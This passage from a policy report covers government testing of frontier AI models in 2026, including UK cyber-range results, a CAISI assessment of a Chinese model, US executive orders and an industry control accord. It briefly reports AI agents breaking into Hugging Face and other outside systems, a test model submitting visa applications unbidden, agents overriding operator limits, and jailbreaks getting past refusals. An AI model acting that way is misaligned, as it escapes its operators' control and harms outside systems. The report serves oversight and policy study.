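The range in that report, Zero Energy, is the hardest the institute has built. It simulates a company's network and took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for a model to find, and its builders followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to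 real companies. The aim was to find out whether a model could discover and use a route into such a network by itself, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
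| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. That was a little over a third of the time and about 40% of the money that its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

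Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. But even that rate would be alarming at this price, because an attacker who fails can pay for another attempt.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three test conditions that favoured the models: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters a good deal because a typical successful run lasted most of a day, during which staff at a well-protected company might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge, since nobody can be sure how the models would have done without it. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could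 direct the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra at a real company and get in.

The conditions weaken the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less. The institute also tested this older OpenAI model with its safeguards disabled, and it failed every attempt on the same range. The head start cannot explain the difference between no successes and 23 unless it was available only to the newer models.

A comparison with April is less exact, because the institute used a different range. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. No other frontier model had averaged more than 16 steps, according to CyberScoop. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded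 in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a range that simulates an industrial control system. With so few attempts, the improvement could be partly luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out that far ahead nearly one time in five.

The change between April and November is much harder to put down to luck. In April the best model sometimes got through a weak network with a built-in route, and by November two models reliably got through a stronger network without one. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance. Because the report covers only OpenAI's models, a government can't learn from it whether OpenAI is ahead or several developers have reached the same point. The institute expects to test other companies' models.

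The Zero Energy range took five months to build, but after one round of tests it has also become less useful for measuring models. If every run succeeds, the success rate can't show whether the next model is better, so the institute will have to rely on time and cost or build a harder test.

### What the result says about OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's account of the next generation of models, a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and rated GPT-6.2 Astra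 "Critical" at launch.

The institute said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Zero Energy is mostly evidence for the second route, because the network was hardened and the models had to work out their own way in. It is weaker evidence for the first, which concerns many real systems rather than one simulated company. On a strict reading, a network that nobody is defending may also not count as fully hardened. Still, it would be odd to dismiss the rating for these reasons, since a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product is.

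Agreement about the rating did not settle whether the model should be on sale. OpenAI wrote the definition, applied it and decided to launch, and a "Critical" rating has no consequences under British law. OpenAI's case for release must rest largely on its safeguards, which the Zero Energy test deliberately excluded. The test's most direct effect was on defenders. After the results came out, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A testing body can prompt this kind of response without any power over developers, but the burden then falls on the hospitals and companies that might be attacked.

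### Safeguards and loss of control

In a letter to the Prime Minister dated 29 November 2026, the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute published the letter the next day at the Prime Minister's request (AI Security Institute, 2026). Its judgement covers future systems, whereas a safeguard test can show only that a particular protection stopped a particular set of attempts on a current model.

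On loss of control, the institute said companies were using AI to build their next models, and it saw evidence that this was speeding up development. It was highly uncertain how far this could go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. It believed that, if development continued as it was going, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, but it was highly uncertain about this too. Burnham read this conclusion to a committee of MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

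Burnham was less cautious than his advisers. He spoke of the world "approaching a dangerous tipping point", leaving out most of the letter's uncertainty. The Zero Energy result is a measurement that another laboratory could in principle repeat, while the letter's conclusion is an expert judgement about where development is heading. That judgement deserves weight because the institute's staff see models that few outsiders do, but it includes no probability, and neither does the UN panel's brief on the same subject.

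The letter also shows that the institute's influence comes through the Prime Minister. Within a day of receiving it, he had quoted it in Parliament, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and named four principles for international talks. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Experts working inside a company could observe a model during training, which a test just before release would be too late to do. They would still need the developer's permission to work there.

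### Whether voluntary access is enough

Critics of voluntary testing got their clearest example in September 2026. The White House wanted American officials to review new models before the institute did, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that relies on Politico, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses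 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Narayan said that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The White House caused the short interruption with a request, without passing a law or publicly threatening a penalty, and the institute had no contract or statute it could use to insist on access. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already called safeguards that depend on companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile" and warned that the government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis, as the law firm Burges Salmon reported. When an MP made a similar complaint in the Commons in May 2026, the minister pointed to rules that already apply where people use AI and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. Neither would help the institute test whether an unreleased model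 can break into networks.

Developers may also influence what the public learns. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, told Burnham at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reasons to redact details, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding information that would help an attacker, but an evaluator that needs the company's consent for its next test would find it hard to dispute a redaction.

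Defenders of the present arrangement reply that cooperation works. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker cited Matt Clifford, an adviser to successive prime ministers, who considers the institute world leading in its ability to test models. The speaker wanted only a short law requiring existing regulators to follow certain principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Zero Energy test supports this side to some extent. OpenAI provided an unreleased model with its protections removed, and the institute could then publish findings that are uncomfortable for OpenAI's customers. A regulator that could impose fines might have received documents from the company's lawyers instead of a model. Engineers who speak frankly with a research body might also say much less to an official who could use their words in court.

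Parliament could combine cooperation with compulsion by leaving the institute as a research body and giving a separate regulator the power to require testing when a developer refuses. Most evaluations would continue as they do now, and engineers could talk to testers who had no part in enforcement, but developers would know that refusing could lead to compulsory testing. This could still damage trust if the institute had to pass everything it learned to the regulator, so a law would need to say what the institute may keep confidential.

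A British statute could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it could hardly force an American company to hand over a model it had not offered there. Had such a law existed in September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British requirement that conflicted with an American request. They might have kept sharing their models, or delayed their British launch until the two governments reached an agreement. Because the US market is much larger, Britain could not have counted on the companies to put its requirement first. Under the law, though, a company would have needed a legal reason to withhold a model, rather than being able to simply decline.

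## Model testing by the US Commerce Department

CAISI, the centre that tests AI models for the US government, has about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, although most of the leading AI developers are American. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2026 it signed agreements with three more companies and lost two directors. The administration reportedly told it to pause its public reports on models.

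### From AI safety to "super intelligence"

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Much of its early work concerned misuse. In 2024 it drafted guidance on "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that people could use for harm as well as good, and invited companies to comment. SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 members, replied in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024).

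Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed its task. The centre still evaluates dangerous capabilities and writes voluntary guidance, and it is now industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. NIST also expects it to assess foreign models, including for hidden back doors, follow international competition in AI, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, and one was about tracking competition with China. The other two, secure deployment and protecting US AI from adversaries, come closest to the original institute's work.

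An office that both tests American AI models and promotes them abroad has a reason to play down their faults. But foreign customers may be more willing to buy a model that a credible tester has examined.

The renaming in autumn 2026 changed much less. The tasks NIST lists for CAISSI are nearly the same as those Lutnick announced in 2025. The new name followed a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

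The centre also does some work on loss of control, which the list leaves out. In October 2026 it wrote guidance on the subject with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers cases in which AI agents, without instructions from anyone, take significant actions that compromise the limits or security measures their operator has set. It contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate such agents, from designing technical controls to notifying the government.

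### Agreements with developers

Congress has not given the centre power to demand a model, delay its release or order changes to it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The AI centre can test closed models if their developers agree, but it cannot impose standards.

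The centre made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, covering tests before and after release. Under the terms summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers "may provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards, as OpenAI did for the UK institute, but they are not required to.

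Officials do not block releases under these agreements, although their reviews could affect how and when a model reaches the public (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). A company that learns of a serious weakness has its own reasons to fix it, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

The government also has some leverage as a customer. According to NIST, the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems during purchasing. An agency needs no new law to decline to buy a model that does badly. The developer would lose some sales but could still sell the model to others.

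### The assessment of a Chinese model

The centre has published assessments of several Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without an agreement. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and then GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. For the second evaluation, described in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

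The centre compared GLM-5.2 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it accessed through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions of these models without their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
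| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (capture the flag) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

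ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The test awards up to 16 points, called flags, for results ranging from reproducing a crash to running the attacker's own code. GLM-5.2 earned about a fifth of the available flags, just over half as many as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

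The gap almost disappears in science and mathematics, partly because all five models score close to 100%. It is much wider on the programming test, PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private so that models can't have seen the answers in training. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the centre found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

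The centre combined the results using item response theory, a method from human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The centre estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better should solve it about 91% of the time.

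On this scale, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. On a separate scale for cyber skills, it was level with Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. A model's cyber skills can be stronger or weaker than its overall score suggests, so the cyber scale is more useful for judging the risk of attacks.

The centre found that GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round refusals). But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The biology test measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct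 or would have helped anyone make a weapon.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals, so even good refusals offer limited protection. The centre published its findings on 17 July, a month after GLM-5.2's release, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The findings could help companies decide whether to use the model, but they came too late to affect who could download it.

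### NIST's separate evaluation platform

NIST announced another testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, ten days later. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. According to NIST, the programme is run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISSI, and offers researchers a closed environment for their tests. NIST lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks among CAISSI's tasks. A good result on the new platform would not mean that CAISSI had checked whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

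### Budget and leadership

In November 2026, the Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, the same amount the original institute received in March 2024. The institute had no testing agreements then, and the centre now has them with five developers. The funding gap with Britain could widen, since the British government announced in October that it would give its own institute more money.

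The budget limits what the centre can build, and a simulated network like the UK institute's Zero Energy takes months of work. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre relied on several benchmarks made by other organisations, although it also wrote some of its own. It tested AI agents with Inspect, software that the UK institute maintains.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reports. A well-funded centre might benefit the company by weakening the case for the bills in Congress that would create a regulator. OpenAI can refuse the centre's voluntary tests, but it could not refuse a regulator in the same way.

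The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days. Chris Fall had taken over by early May, when the centre announced its three new agreements, but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. An acting director with another full-time job is probably in a weaker position to argue with the White House over what the centre may publish.

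### The pause in public reports

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the 2 June executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. The executive order had given the NSA, an intelligence agency, authority to decide which models pass its cyber threshold, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

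A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. The argument is weaker for reports like the one on GLM-5.2, which gives scores and methods but no working attacks.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the pause because he wanted the centre to be able to publish as much of its research as possible. Senator Budd's office (2026) argued that this would help American competitiveness, because the country's developers of models and benchmarks can learn from the centre's work. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press.

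The centre continued to publish some work during the pause. It released its GLM-5.2 assessment five weeks after the Journal's story, and its guidance on incidents in October. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which contains draft methods for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person attempting a task. The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause when it wrote earlier that month that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". However, in late November the latest model assessment on the centre's page was still the one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra that month, Americans who wanted a government's findings on its cyber skills had to wait for Britain's.

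### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press's November story about the centre's informal reporting to a White House office relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence under the arrangement. Political staff could alter a finding that embarrassed an American company, or use another to punish a company the president dislikes. The pause in public reports makes this harder to rule out, because outsiders cannot compare the testers' findings with what the White House announces. Congress would also find it difficult to establish who gave which instruction, because the arrangement is informal.

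Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. White House backing might also get it earlier or deeper access to models than its agreements guarantee, since in September OpenAI and Anthropic held back new models from the UK institute after only a request from the White House. But that episode also supports the critics, because the White House used its influence to interrupt another government's testing. A larger budget and a return to publishing assessments of American models would be good evidence that the centre had gained from the change. By late November there was no public sign of either.

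## The White House's voluntary review of new models

Since June 2026 the White House has made its own arrangements for frontier models, with only a small role for the Commerce Department's testing centre. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. In September six companies signed an accord on how they would control their models, and in October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy. Companies can legally decline to take part in any of this.

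### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 allowed 60 days to set up the review. Three departments share the work: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), through the National Security Agency; and Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, but NIST makes none of the decisions.

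The departments first develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording does not make entirely clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

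A developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. The order gives the agencies no power to demand a closed model, so a developer that never asks can release its model without learning the answer.

If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners get the model before the public launch. The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders. Thirty days would be much longer than the four days the UK institute had for its November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the order sets no minimum.

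The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, aiming to strengthen critical infrastructure. A bank with early access could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers could buy the same tool. Section 2 of the order supports this with a Treasury-led clearinghouse, where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also tells CISA to help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

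The order does not say what happens if the reviewers conclude that a model is dangerous. Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. A developer could therefore release a model after 30 days even if the NSA objected. Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it relies on existing criminal law and sets no conditions for releasing a model.

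### A benchmark for hacking only

The order's section on frontier models uses cyber capability to decide which models are covered and names no test for biology, chemistry or loss of control. A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The government could still test it under CAISI's agreements with developers, which cover biological and chemical weapons. But the order provides no 30-day review for such a model and no period for selected defenders to prepare.

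There was a case for starting with cyber, because by June 2026 frontier models had already found serious flaws in widely used software, whereas the evidence on biological weapons was much less certain. The NSA also has long experience of breaking into and defending networks, but little in virology.

A hacking benchmark gives partial information about the risk of loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July needed considerable skill, and a high score could have warned officials that a model had it. But the benchmark measures what a model can do when asked, not whether it would break into a system that nobody told it to attack. A review shortly before release would also have come too late to prevent the July break-in.

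### The unpublished framework of August

The order left the details to a framework that officials would design with developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a White House official's statement that the framework was completed by the deadline. On 4 August the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. Two days later, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration did not plan to let anyone else read it.

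Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed or from other press reports. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. "National security" could be broader than the order's cyber threshold, though Stanciuc describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. Officials from several agencies would run the review together. They reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, though they had earlier been open to less finished versions. The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to change anything.

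During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees could make only limited use of it. This is the only reported provision that affects internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own unreleased models. It would apply for at most 30 days near the end of development, when companies may already have used the model internally for months.

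The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This spares their developers a review, but it also excludes the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that most worry the US government. CAISSI can still test those models. Some companies that publish weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

Nolan reports no official reason for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the benchmarking process, which explains some of the secrecy, since a public document could not describe the tests or the threshold. But the order does not require officials to hide the rest of the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay.

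### Objections, and the case for secrecy

Smaller developers complained that only a handful of companies had been included. They worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, but because the process is secret, customers may not know which models the government has reviewed. The selection of trusted partners could give large companies a more tangible advantage. If banks and utilities get early access to the biggest developers' models and build their defences around them, a smaller competitor may find it hard to win those customers later.

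Other critics disagreed about whether the government was doing too much or too little. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Thierer's description is legally wrong, because Section 3(c) forbids a licence, but he has a point in practice. The White House easily interrupted the UK institute's testing in September, which suggests that large developers don't feel entirely free to refuse.

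On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. They included R Street and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules. In their letter (ARI, 2026), the organisations argued that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could help those companies capture their regulators, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. They also warned that the process carried "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public".

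The order contains no such power, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies agreed to something stronger, such as delaying a launch if the NSA objects. Some people would welcome such a promise and others would call it licensing, but they cannot debate it without seeing the text of the agreements.

Part of the framework needs to be secret. Developers who saw the benchmark's tasks might train a model on the answers, and those who knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. Foreign governments might also learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the NSA considers feasible, and thieves could use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for a powerful unreleased model. But these reasons don't apply to basic facts such as who conducts a review, what a company must submit and what happens after a bad result. The signatories accepted that officials might withhold some portions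 for national security. They asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and only the standards seem likely to overlap much with the classified material.

Publishing the procedure would not show that the tests are good. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. If the benchmark were too easy or too hard, or missed an important type of attack, the NSA would have to find the flaw in its own work.

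The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for the government under contract. Examples are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. The centres would act as outside assessors while cleared federal agencies kept the final decision, roughly as happens when the government approves cloud services for its own use. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers. Under the proposal, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centres could probably correct technical errors, but they would be in a weaker position to dispute a designation that the department wanted for political reasons.

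The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified for early access and complain if officials passed it over for a better-connected one.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, was not among the six. The accord is about a page long, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control and audit that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

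1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
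4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

If an agent under test finds a way onto the internet, the first layer should detect and stop the connection. If no alarm sounds, the internal team should find out why, and the external auditor should notice if that team has been careless. The board committee would hear about the failure from people who do not report to the manager responsible for it. This could help with the kind of corporate failure that Tucker and colleagues describe.

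The accord is broader than the executive order. It covers biological and chemical risks, mentions alignment and applies during training, before the order's review begins. But it contains no benchmark or threshold, and the government does not examine anything. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, so they will help decide what the audit checks.

Large companies use a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It works for accounts partly because the law requires them to be accurate and a regulator can punish a company or auditor that falsifies them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. An auditor's bad report would go to the board, which could still launch the model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

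The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could conceivably give the accord some force. It can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so against companies that broke public promises about privacy. A developer that advertised its independent audits but never commissioned any might face such action. A case over a superficial audit would be harder to build, because the accord doesn't define a good audit.

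The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The Super Intelligence Force

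On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which deals with AI in general despite its name. His order on the new terminology keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence for now, as Open Magazine reports, and gives his science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four runs an agency that specialises in testing AI models. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the secretaries of defence and the Treasury,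 and Sacks as further members.

The task force coordinates federal policy and is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Within 120 days, it must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would assess risks while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). A body can reasonably try to do both, but Clayton's statement ruled out, or at least discouraged, recommendations for heavier regulation before the work began.

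The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. If the 120 days run from that date, they end in mid-February 2027. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes three committees. Michael leads one on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also run a working group on carrying out the accord. The working group gives the government some role in following up on the companies' promises, but no power to enforce them.

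Michael's committee has the most practical job, which is to develop a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The government could then alert other companies or a victim who had not noticed the intrusion. The system's value will depend on what counts as a reportable event and how quickly companies must report it. The task force had announced neither by mid-October.

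*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force's leaders had already told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The warning came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Yet the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing by AI companies. The task force has no penalties of its own. The two agencies can enforce existing law, but they can penalise a company for telling the White House late only if a statute already required it to report.

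Its known record in early December still consisted mainly of that warning and the decisions of the first meeting.

### The science advisers' report

At the October meeting the task force also decided to commission the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study AI risk. Trump re-established this group of outside experts by Executive Order 14177, and it advises him on how to strengthen American leadership in science and technology, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

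Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the study will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications; and "model control and accountability". The last two go beyond what the June order measures. "Model control" could include loss of control, or it could mean something narrower, such as who may use a model and who is liable for it.

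Sacks will lead the study, according to Reuters. He is a member of the task force that commissioned it, and in September he publicly credited Trump's leadership for the companies accepting responsibility. He may find it awkward to conclude that self-policing is inadequate. The council's scientists could balance this by publishing their evidence and any disagreements along with the conclusions.

The council appears not to have published the report by early December 2026, and the October announcements set no separate deadline for it. It would have to arrive before mid-February to inform the task force's own report. If the council recommends testing models for biological risk or loss of control, Trump could add such tests to the voluntary review with another executive order. Making them compulsory would almost certainly require a law passed by Congress.

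## Binding rules and fines in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places duties, including some compulsory testing, on companies that offer highly capable models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office by fining companies and, in extreme cases, taking a model off the market. By early December it had demanded information from developers but had not found a violation or fined anyone.

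### Which models the Act covers

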